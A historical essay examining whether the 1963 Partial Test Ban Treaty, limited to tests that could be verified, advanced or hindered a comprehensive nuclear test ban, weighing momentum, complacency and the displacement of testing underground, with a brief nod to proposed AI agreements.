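# Whether partial agreements limited to what can be verified help or hinder comprehensive ones

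## Why the 1963 test ban left underground tests out

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground. All three governments said they wanted to end every kind of test, and they had negotiated for five years to do so, but the treaty covered only tests they could monitor from outside one another's territory. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, did not open for signature until 1996 and has not entered into force.

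The 1963 treaty is a partial agreement because it limits only some forms of the activity its parties say they want to end or control, whereas a comprehensive agreement covers every significant form. Negotiators choose between the two when verification, the means by which one party judges whether another is keeping its word, works for some forms of an activity but not others. People who now propose international limits on artificial intelligence face the same choice.

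A partial agreement limited to what can be verified might help or hinder a comprehensive one in three ways, and one treaty can have all three effects. It might create momentum, making a comprehensive agreement more likely through trust, institutions, legal commitments or better verification. It might create complacency, making one less likely by relieving the concern that drove the demand for it. It might also cause displacement, in which effort moves from the restricted form of an activity to an unrestricted one, as when a weapons laboratory stops testing in the air and starts testing underground.

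### What each kind of test gives away

Fallout put the test ban on the agenda. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with a yield (the energy released, measured against TNT) of about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat fell ill with radiation sickness, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Talks on a ban began the next year.

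Fallout is also evidence of a nuclear test. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* described for American intelligence officers the detection methods that Western and Soviet-bloc experts agreed on at Geneva in the summer of 1958. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave, emits a radio pulse and scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect within days. Meteors can produce similar pressure waves and lightning similar radio pulses, but the debris shows that the explosion was nuclear. In the oceans, sound carries so well that instruments can pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away.

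Verification was weakest in space. The experts had no experience of tests at great heights and discussed satellites with radiation detectors only in theory. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that as late as 1962 an American panel thought tests in outer space or in inland waters would be hard to detect. Detection in the three environments the treaty eventually covered was therefore never perfect, but it was good enough for governments to accept the risk.

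The debris from a deep underground test stays in the rock, so the test can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves. The experts relied on the fastest of these, the P-wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should first move the ground down in at least some places. But if the explosion is small, background noise can hide that first movement. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in September 1957. About ten earthquakes a day send out waves as large as Rainier's.

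Detecting a tremor was therefore much easier than identifying its cause, so the West wanted on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors would visit the place where a suspicious tremor began. They would look for fresh shafts, tunnels and equipment and, if suspicion was strong enough, drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville pointed out that without such visits, a government could explain away even a large underground explosion as an earthquake.

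### The inspection deadlock

The Geneva experts reported in August 1958 that a network of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships could identify about 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 events a year and the American side at 100. Relying on the report, the three powers stopped testing that autumn and opened negotiations on a full ban.

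American confidence in the report lasted about four months. In January 1959 the US delegation announced that underground tests in Nevada the previous October had produced weaker signals than expected, so many more earthquakes looked like an explosion of a given size. The Geneva network would reach its 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, then calculated that firing a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might muffle its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money on ways to get round it.

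Some of these doubts turned out to be badly wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales note that the figure was approximately zero by the early 1970s. They judge that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963. The boundary between verifiable and unverifiable tests had been estimated from very little data.

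Several compromises failed before the 1963 treaty. President Eisenhower proposed in April 1959 to ban only "policeable" tests, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused, arguing that the Americans would keep testing underground and in space. In 1960 the two sides were close to agreeing on a ban that exempted small underground tests, until Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within two weeks.

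By then the dispute had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet soil. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the United States asked for 12 to 20 in 1961 and eventually came down to seven. The Soviet Union offered three, then none, then two or three again in December 1962. That last offer rested partly on a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately suggested two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter was present, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

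The gap between three and seven inspections was small, but each figure marked a political limit at home. Khrushchev thought of inspectors as spies. In his memoirs, quoted in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), he wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." President Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. James Goodby, who worked on the American drafts, recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive of diplomats, that most of his colleagues doubted the Senate would accept three inspections but thought it might accept five. According to the National Academies, neither leader apparently felt secure enough to propose five. The two sides also hadn't settled what inspectors could do on arrival, and the Soviet negotiators wouldn't discuss it until the Americans accepted three.

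In November 1961 Moscow proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with a moratorium on underground tests. The West refused because nobody could check the moratorium. In August 1962 Moscow turned down a treaty that covered only the three environments because it allowed testing to continue. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, Khrushchev and Kennedy both wanted an agreement of some kind. In a speech on 2 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections and offered a ban covering the same three environments, without the moratorium.

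### The terms of the treaty

Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev would not agree to "even one single inspection". That left a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the negotiators finished the text in ten days.

Article I of the treaty, in the transcript accompanying the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, prohibits any nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It also prohibits explosions anywhere else, including underground, that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. Richards and Zavales explain that the drafters added this so that nobody could cover a surface explosion with a little earth and call it an underground test.

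The treaty has no article on verification. Each party relies on its national technical means, which are its own instruments for monitoring others from outside their territory, such as seismometers, air samplers and satellites. Both sides considered these adequate for detecting tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and they avoided the problem of inspections by leaving out underground tests.

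The preamble commits the parties to seek a permanent end to every kind of nuclear weapon test and to keep negotiating towards one. Article I adds that the ban does not rule out a later treaty covering underground tests. Neither passage sets a deadline, and the parties scheduled no conference to review progress.

The negotiators did leave a way to change the treaty. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can require a conference to consider it. Adoption takes a majority of all parties, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so each of the three has a veto. The negotiators wrote this rule for reasons that had little to do with reaching a full ban. According to the National Academies' account, the Americans accepted it, along with a right to withdraw on three months' notice, when they gave up a clause that would have permitted peaceful explosions in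 the atmosphere.

### Compared with what?

On 28 August 1962, diplomats in Geneva argued over whether a partial test ban would be a step forward. The United States and Britain had put forward two drafts the day before, one for a full ban and one for a partial ban. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) contains the exchange.

Joseph Godber, for Britain, argued that states could already test in four environments, so banning tests in three of them would not make underground tests any more legal, and would bring more odium on any state that still conducted them. Dean called the partial treaty a place to start and denied that it could replace a full ban. He added that no existing nuclear power had made its first test underground, so the treaty would discourage newcomers.

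Vasily Kuznetsov, for the Soviet Union, said that mankind was demanding a full ban, and that a treaty outlawing only three kinds of test would legalise the fourth and let states go on testing without fear of condemnation. He quoted Dean's own list of what small underground tests could achieve, which included new tactical weapons and perhaps a pure fusion bomb. He also warned of "false illusions" that the danger of war had diminished. Much of this was propaganda from a government that was testing in the atmosphere that month, but even if Kuznetsov was insincere, he could still be right that testing would move underground and that a partial ban would make people complacent. When Khrushchev agreed to the treaty a year later, he still believed it would not stop the arms race. He told Harriman so, and said it would "only satisfy public opinion" about contamination, though he thought that a big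 thing in itself.

Godber and Kuznetsov could both have been right, since Godber compared the treaty with having no treaty and Kuznetsov compared it with a comprehensive ban. Hailsham made both comparisons in the Kremlin when he said that his prime minister preferred a comprehensive ban but thought a ban in three environments was better than none.

Judging the treaty requires both comparisons and some idea of how likely each alternative was. Suppose a full ban is worth 1, no treaty is worth 0, and a partial treaty is worth *b* for as long as it stands alone. If the chance of a full ban is *p* when the parties refuse the partial treaty and *q* when they accept it, then refusing is worth *p* and accepting is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Momentum makes *q* larger than *p*, complacency makes it smaller, and displacement reduces *b*.

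In an invented example where *b* is 0.25 and accepting the partial treaty cuts the chance of a full ban from 30 percent to 10 percent, accepting is worth 0.325 and refusing is worth 0.30. Accepting is slightly better, despite severe complacency. If displacement then lowers *b* to 0.1, accepting is worth only 0.19, and the parties should have held out. This calculation ignores timing, although a full ban in 1965 would have been worth more than one in 1996. Historians still argue over whether a full ban was attainable in 1963 because nobody can observe *p*.

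Comparing the years before and after the treaty is a poor way to judge how much testing it pushed underground. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed, but some of the shift would probably have happened without the treaty. American laboratories had begun moving tests underground in 1957, partly because they had waited up to three weeks at a time for winds that would carry fallout away safely. Kennedy had also already suspended atmospheric tests in June 1963, for as long as other countries held off too. The treaty did contribute to the shift, since the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support.

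Seismologists became far better at identifying underground explosions after 1963, but this is weak evidence that the partial ban built momentum towards a comprehensive one. Much of the improvement came from Project Vela, a large American research programme that began in 1959, four years before the treaty.

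## Nuclear testing after 1963

Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain continued testing underground for almost thirty years. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 1,790 tests by the three countries, about two thirds of them after 1963. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992.

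The table below divides that tally by environment. It draws on the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) and the *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, a digest of the official Russian list.

| Country | Air, space and water, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Air, space and water, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 | Total |
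|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 | 715 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 45 |
| All three | 455 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 | 1,790 |

These are counts of tests, and one test could involve several bombs. The 496 Soviet underground tests comprised 748 explosions. A quarter of those tests were "peaceful" explosions with no direct military purpose, including 39 that sent seismic waves deep into the earth for geologists. The United States held 27 peaceful tests.

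### The five years before and after

The United States held 229 nuclear tests from 1964 to 1968, compared with 183 from 1958 to 1962, but these totals are misleading because it observed a moratorium from 31 October 1958 to 15 September 1961. It held all 183 earlier tests in the remaining 25 months or so, a rate of about 86 a year, whereas the rate after the treaty was 46 a year.

The United States tested less often after the treaty than in the years just before it, but much more often than in the early 1950s. It held 109 tests in 1957–58 and 106 in 1961–62, an average of more than 50 a year in both periods. Both periods were unusual, because all three powers hurried to finish tests in the autumn of 1958 before the moratorium began, and the tests of 1961–62 followed a gap of nearly three years. From 1951 to 1956, the United States averaged only 13 tests a year.

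The five-year claim is false for the Soviet Union. Soviet tests fell from 172 in 1958–62 to 75 in 1964–68, and the combined total for all three powers fell from 362 to 307. The Soviet Union had held only two underground tests before the treaty, one in 1961 and one in 1962, and it built up slowly, with nine in 1964 and 14 in 1965. By 1978 it was holding 31 a year, compared with 19 for the United States. Britain, which shared the American site in Nevada, held no tests between 1965 and 1974.

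### Fallout

The treaty had a much larger effect on the energy released into the air than on the number of tests. Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* puts the total yield of Soviet tests at about 230 megatons for 1961–65, nearly all of it from atmospheric tests before the treaty, and at under 7 megatons for 1966–70, all from underground tests. At Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, 26 years of underground testing released less than 11 megatons.

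Much less radioactive debris escaped, too. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, tests in Nevada normally spread detectable radioactivity beyond the site before September 1961, but rarely did so afterward, although some underground tests leaked. Carbon-14, which atmospheric explosions create, reached nearly twice its natural level in the air of the northern hemisphere around the time of the treaty and has fallen since as oceans and plants have absorbed it.

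France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, China starting with its first bomb in October 1964. France stopped atmospheric testing in 1974 and China in 1980, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*, after about 50 French and 23 Chinese tests. Both then tested only underground. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* gives their atmospheric tests a combined yield of about 32 megatons, compared with 247 for Soviet atmospheric tests. The two countries therefore reduced the treaty's benefit but did not come close to cancelling it.

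Estimates of the harm from fallout do not measure how many lives the treaty saved. Burr and Montford, who call the treaty a public health success, cite a 2001 American government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Those tests took place before the treaty, whose benefit depends on how many atmospheric tests the three powers would otherwise have held after 1963. Nobody knows that number, but the benefit was probably large, since two more years of Soviet testing like 1961–62 would have nearly doubled the total energy the country had released into the atmosphere since 1949.

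### The four safeguards

President Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to get the treaty through the Senate. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its lead only by testing "in all environments". They also feared that a treaty would produce "euphoria" and lead the country to lower its guard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009). They made their support conditional on four commitments, known as the safeguards:

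1. a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests;
2. modern weapons laboratories, with research that would attract and keep good scientists;
3. the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly, if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

In his assurances to the Senate's leaders on 10 September 1963, Kennedy wrote that everyone must hope for a more comprehensive treaty, but that until then "our underground testing program will continue". The Senate approved the partial treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19.

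The Chiefs also wrote criteria for judging whether the government was keeping its promises. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a congressional hearing that October, reprints them. Under the first safeguard, the underground programme should include "as many as feasible of the objectives" of the tests the country would have held without restrictions. The programme should make full use of the weapons laboratories, and the government should expand them if they couldn't keep up. Displacing tests underground was therefore official American policy before the treaty came into force.

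The safeguards led to more funding for testing almost at once. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed and tested American bombs, more than doubled its testing budget for fiscal 1964, from $94.0 million to $203.8 million. Spending on underground tests rose by nearly half, from $88.0 million to $130.6 million. An even larger increase went to the third safeguard. Crews were dredging the harbour at Johnston Island in the Pacific and fitting out aircraft so that the United States could begin testing existing weapons in the atmosphere within two months of a decision, and the more elaborate tests of weapons effects within six.

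The safeguards gave the laboratories a new argument for things they already wanted. The Commission also asked for 12 new building projects, including an extension to the cafeteria at the Livermore laboratory in California. Another was an occupational health laboratory at Los Alamos, which the Bureau of the Budget had cut from an earlier request. When a congressman asked why the case for it had suddenly become so strong, General Austin Betts, who ran the Commission's weapons division, replied that the country had decided "to show the people in the laboratory that weapons work is still important".

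Because of the safeguards, underground testing also had defenders in Congress. Craig Hosmer, a member of the joint committee, assumed the committee would oversee the safeguards and thought the administration was asking for too little. He estimated that the programme needed about a billion dollars in capital spending and a quarter of a billion a year after that. Anyone who later wanted to cut back underground testing would have to explain why a president's written promise no longer applied.

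The promise to test underground lasted much longer than the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests. President Ford weakened the readiness requirement in 1976, partly because underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, and Congress prohibited spending on readiness in 1993. The promise to test underground, which was the first safeguard, kept its original wording until 1990, when the Senate replaced "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" with "effective and continuing".

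The fourth safeguard, better monitoring, had a different effect because it funded instruments that could also help verify a comprehensive ban. It was the largest item in the Defense Department's share of the programme. The Office of the Historian's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* lists $101.1 million for monitoring in fiscal 1964, out of $244.5 million, and a proposed $127.6 million for the following year. The Chiefs wanted to catch cheating under the partial treaty, but better monitoring would also weaken the main technical objection to a full ban.

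Monitoring never became perfect. The *General Summary* lists 61 of the 340 Soviet underground tests at Semipalatinsk as missing from the well-documented open records of Western seismographs. All but one had yields below 20 kilotons. Nearly half either yielded less than one ton or were masked by a larger, almost simultaneous explosion.

### What the laboratories could do underground

In 1963 nobody knew how useful underground testing would be. Representatives of the weapons laboratories told the Senate that confining tests underground would limit their work. Eight years later Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, gave a much more favourable account, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. He said tests since 1963 had made possible two new missiles as built, the submarine-launched Poseidon and the land-based Minuteman III. Without those tests, he said, the missiles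 built instead would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. He said the tests had also made an effective defence against ballistic missiles possible.

Much of this work concerned whether a missile and its warheads would survive nearby nuclear explosions during launch and re-entry. Underground tests gave designers what Walske called "fairly reliable knowledge" of this. Both new missiles could carry several warheads, which complicated later arms-control negotiations. Walske was defending his own programme and may have overstated its value, but the weapons he described existed. On the Soviet side, the official list gives weapons improvement as the purpose of 230 of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk.

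Very large explosions were harder to move underground. The biggest Soviet test of 1961–65 yielded about 50 megatons, and the biggest of 1971–75 about 4, according to Atomic Archive. But Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in 1963 that designers could check weapons of ten megatons or more by testing underground at lower yields. Only later agreements set a stricter limit on yield, of 150 kilotons.

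The treaty did more to restrict research on the effects of nuclear explosions. McNamara said scientists could study some of these effects only poorly underground, or not at all. They could not, for example, repeat underground the 1962 Starfish test, in which the United States exploded a bomb of more than a megaton 400 kilometres above the Pacific and unexpectedly damaged satellites at great distances. Underground testing also cost more. The Americans had to open a new part of the Nevada site, Pahute Mesa, for larger explosions, and planned to extend it into an Air Force gunnery range.

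Confining tests to underground sites did not stop more countries from becoming nuclear powers either, although Arthur Dean had hoped in 1962 that it would. India (1974), Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006) all conducted their first tests underground.

### How much testing the treaty displaced

When the United States signed the treaty, it was already testing underground at about the same rate as it did afterwards. All ten of its tests in late 1961 were underground. In 1962 it held 96 tests, including about 40 in the atmosphere over the Pacific and four military effects tests in Nevada that July. Excluding those two groups, it held roughly 60 underground tests in the fifteen and a half months through the end of 1962, or slightly under 50 a year, compared with 46 a year in 1964–68. Betts told the joint committee that over the previous two years the laboratories had settled into "a steady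 state level of underground testing", after years of testing "in spurts".

Most American underground testing would therefore probably have gone ahead without the treaty. The treaty ended the atmospheric tests that the United States had been holding alongside the underground ones, and the laboratories then pursued as many of the same aims as they could underground. The extra money did not immediately produce more tests. The United States held 43 underground tests of its own in 1963, 45 in 1964 and 38 in 1965, so the money may have paid for more ambitious experiments or prevented a decline. The safeguards mattered more over the long run, because a programme that a president might have cut became a commitment to Congress.

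The Soviet record shows much clearer displacement. Before the treaty, the Soviet Union had held 219 tests in the air, in space and under water, and only two underground. It then held 494 more, all underground. Soviet laboratories might have moved some of that work underground anyway, as the Americans had, but nothing in their record before 1963 suggests they were about to. They would probably have continued testing with or without the treaty, but it determined where they tested and seems to have slowed them down for the first few years.

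Moving the tests underground barely weakened the treaty's protection against fallout, because most of the debris stayed in the rock. But the treaty lost most of its value as a limit on new weapons, because the laboratories could do most of their important work underground too.

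## Whether the 1963 treaty took away the pressure for a full ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty let the weapons laboratories continue most of their work through underground tests. Critics argue that it also weakened the public campaign that might have stopped them, because fear of fallout drove that campaign and the treaty ended most of the fallout. Once people stopped worrying, in their view, governments had little reason to accept a full ban, which meant giving up new weapon designs and, for the Soviet Union, admitting foreign inspectors.

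Fallout certainly fell after the treaty, but it is harder to show that the treaty caused the campaign to collapse, and harder still to show that a longer campaign would have won a full ban.

### How fallout put pressure on governments

Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, traced the rise and fall of American concern about nuclear weapons. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, began appearing in wheat and milk. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) launched its campaign with a large advertisement in the *New York Times* in November 1957, and thousands attended its Madison Square Garden rally in May 1960. Women Strike for Peace began in Washington in 1961 and soon brought 50,000 women out to protest in sixty cities. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the moratorium on testing to continue.

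Many of these people feared nuclear war as much as fallout. When President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare shelters in 1961, so many wrote for advice that his administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. Unlike nuclear war, which was only a possibility, fallout was already contaminating milk.

The campaign worried presidents. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (Peace and Health Blog, 2023), the historian Lawrence Wittner quotes President Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned him that the political losses from more tests would outweigh "the slight military gains".

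Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the same pressure in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). He recalled that women marched around the White House every morning and that Kennedy would tell him, "Your ladies are out there again." One rainy day Kennedy asked where the fallout went, and Wiesner said that rain washed it out of the air. Kennedy looked out of the window, asked whether fallout was coming down there, and rocked in his chair for a long time without speaking.

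For a while, public opinion also kept Washington officially committed to a full ban. In January 1959 John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until the two sides had settled how to verify a wider ban. According to Burr and Montford, Dulles told him this was politically impossible. Dulles thought public relations required the United States to keep offering a full ban, even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept American terms. But Eisenhower offered a partial ban that April, so the constraint was weaker than Dulles believed.

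McCone wanted to protect American weapons development and saw a partial ban as a way to do it. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, had looked for a similar opportunity the previous September. Some of the people who most wanted to keep testing therefore expected a partial ban to help them.

### How the campaign collapsed

The treaty delighted most Americans. David Lawrence, a conservative columnist, wrote of "euphoria", a word the Joint Chiefs of Staff had used in their warnings. Within months the campaign had collapsed. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons, which had multiplied in 1954, became much rarer after 1963.

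Boyer also cites opinion polls. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. In 1965 only 16 percent did, and the issue soon disappeared from the list. Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

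The two poll figures are weak evidence about the treaty. The polls were taken six years apart, and in that time there were crises over Berlin and Cuba, a thaw in relations with Moscow and the start of the large-scale American war in Vietnam. The pollsters asked about war, and a person could worry less about war but still want testing to end. They also asked people to name the most urgent problem, so the share naming nuclear war could fall because another problem had become more urgent.

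The timing of the collapse is better evidence. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote as early as January 1964 that peace movements had flourished a year before, but that the "acute concern and frantic search for solutions did not last long". He attributed the change to the easing of the conflict over Cuba, the test-ban treaty and vague signs of better relations with the Soviet Union. The magazine coverage also fits this explanation, since it rose in the year of the Bikini test and fell after the treaty, even though the arsenals kept growing.

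Some activists treated the treaty as a reason to shift their attention to other issues. Students for a Democratic Society, which became the leading organisation of the student New Left, issued a manifesto soon after the three governments announced the agreement. The manifesto cited the treaty and other "first-step efforts" as evidence that the Kennedy administration deeply wanted to avoid general nuclear war. The group trusted officials in Washington to manage that danger and turned to poverty at home and American intervention abroad.

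Student radicals had reasons besides the treaty for leaving the issue. Many already disliked SANE, which had excluded communists after Senator Thomas Dodd accused it of communist infiltration in 1960. When the students began organising in poor neighbourhoods, they found that residents cared far more about garbage collection than about the arms race. The treaty may have made it easier for them to drop a cause they would have dropped anyway.

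### Other explanations

Boyer treats the treaty as one of several causes of the decline in public concern. He considers whether arms contractors had kept the public quiet, or whether people had gone numb at the thought of annihilation. He finds both explanations insufficient, because the contractors and the threat were present throughout the 1950s and 1960s, while concern rose and then fell.

Several of the causes he prefers came too late to explain the collapse of 1963–64. Publicity for peaceful nuclear power gained momentum only in the mid-1960s. Deterrence, the theory that nuclear weapons prevent war by making retaliation certain, was older but became prominent as official policy later in the decade. The major escalation in Vietnam began in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union disbanded. Some activists did turn to Vietnam earlier. At the University of Wisconsin, a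 student group founded to oppose nuclear testing dropped the issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam.

Vietnam helps explain why the campaign took so long to recover. In a 1969 Gallup poll on the country's two or three most important problems, 63 percent of respondents mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons were grouped together as item nine on the agenda, and the rest of the agenda was about the war. The board agreed that Vietnam had to come first. SANE's leaders then quarrelled over how closely to work with the radical wing of the antiwar movement, and several of them left. In 1969 SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name. British campaigners against nuclear weapons lost ground to the antiwar movement in much the same way.

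Relief at the end of the Cuban crisis cannot by itself explain the decline of the peace movements, since Rabinowitch remembered them still flourishing around the end of 1962. Détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow, is harder to separate from the treaty because it began in the same year. But Boyer notes that in the 1950s opposition to testing weakened when tension rose and surged when it eased, and on that pattern détente should have strengthened the demand for a full ban. Détente probably explains much of the decline in fear of war, but it does not explain well why people lost interest in testing.

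The treaty also helped bring about détente, so supporters who credit it with improving relations must accept that it was partly responsible for any complacency the improvement produced.

The treaty probably caused most of the campaign's sudden collapse, and the Vietnam War was probably the main reason it did not recover. Mass protest did not depend on fallout, however, since nuclear activism began to revive in the late 1970s and grew in the early 1980s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still testing only underground.

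### How much pressure remained

In 1985 the National Academies endorsed the core of the complacency argument, that the treaty had reduced domestic and international pressure for a full ban by ending American and Soviet atmospheric tests. As a result, they wrote, governments made little serious effort to reach one until negotiations resumed 14 years later. Wittner, who admires the treaty, agrees in his article that public pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major concern.

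The 14-year gap had other causes besides complacency. Kennedy died in November 1963 and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, so both leaders who had worked for the test ban were soon gone. President Johnson's arms-control officials concentrated on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and President Nixon's on limiting missiles. Even with a strong public campaign, a full ban would have competed with these projects for the attention of the same officials.

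Some pressure for a full ban remained in Washington. During the Nixon administration, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that "continued international and domestic demands" might create considerable pressure to accept a full ban without adequate verification. They acknowledged that the United States had been committed to seeking a full ban since 1963. The Chiefs had an interest in exaggerating the danger, but they would hardly have raised it if the demand had disappeared.

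A U.S. Senate subcommittee held hearings on a full ban in 1971, 1972 and 1973. The record of the 1973 hearing contains a resolution calling on the president to promote negotiations. Its sponsors cited the 1963 treaty as a promise the country had yet to fulfil, using the preamble to create momentum as the treaty's defenders had hoped.

But a few senators with a legal argument could not replace a mass movement. Eisenhower and Kennedy had worried about world opinion, whereas a president who put off a full ban in these later years risked criticism at a hearing. In 1976 the journalist Peter Ognibene wrote that any politician who spoke of nuclear danger as Kennedy had would seem out of date.

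### Whether a full ban was possible in 1963

The treaty's critics also need to show that more pressure could have produced a full ban. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 that the Moscow talks would seek early agreement on a comprehensive treaty. But the National Academies concluded that a full ban was "clearly out of reach" by the time the talks opened five weeks later.

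The dispute over three or seven inspections a year was only one obstacle. The Soviet Union offered to accept three automatic seismic stations on its territory, while the United States wanted eight to ten. The two sides also had not agreed on how inspectors would work or how the stations would operate. In Moscow, Harriman and Hailsham proposed that scientists from the three countries discuss their differences. Harriman reported to Washington that Khrushchev replied that this would be only a polite exchange of views.

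American military leaders had turned against a full ban. Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, recalls that the Joint Chiefs supported the draft treaty Kennedy inherited and revised in April 1961, but were lukewarm about a new version in August 1962. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) told McNamara that they opposed any treaty without a threshold below which the United States could legally test. They reasoned that Soviet scientists could secretly develop small weapons, and parts of a missile defence, with explosions too weak for Western instruments to detect.

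A compromise of five inspections would not have answered that objection. The Chiefs wanted undetectable tests to remain legal, and a treaty that allowed them would not have been a full ban.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts even about the partial treaty. Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) called it less risky than a full ban but still a military disadvantage, which only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify. A week earlier Kennedy had been so worried about their opposition that he tried to keep them from taking a formal position while Harriman was in Moscow. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange* (2007) quotes him from a tape of a meeting at the time as saying "we would be in a terrible shape" if word got out that the Chiefs had met and called even an atmospheric ban a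 threat. On 12 August the Chiefs gave the treaty qualified support in a statement listed in the Office of the Historian's *August 1963*.

The weapons laboratories and the Atomic Energy Commission were also more hostile to a full ban than to a partial one. Goodby writes that the Commission had never liked a full ban, although its leaders generally supported a limited one. It also wanted to use nuclear explosions for peaceful engineering, which a full ban would probably have ended. Wiesner remembered that opponents of testing limits disliked the partial treaty but would have fought much harder against anything that stopped the development of new weapons.

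The Senate was less willing to accept a full ban than its 80 to 19 vote for the partial treaty suggests. With 99 senators voting, approval required 66 votes, so a full ban would have failed if 15 of the 80 had changed sides. The Chiefs' support had helped to win those votes, and it depended on a promise of underground testing that Kennedy could not have made under a full ban. According to Time's *The Congress*, six of the seven members of a Senate subcommittee on military preparedness saw "serious, and perhaps formidable" military and technical disadvantages even in the partial treaty.

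Even senators who wanted an agreement leaned towards a partial one. Before the Moscow talks, 34 senators led by Hubert Humphrey and Thomas Dodd backed a resolution for a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests if Moscow rejected a full ban. Finney's *34 SENATORS ASK NEW PUSH BY U.S. TO LIMIT A-TESTS* reported an argument that energetic American underground testing would push the Soviet Union to accept safeguards and a ban on underground tests too. The Soviet Union instead built up its own underground programme.

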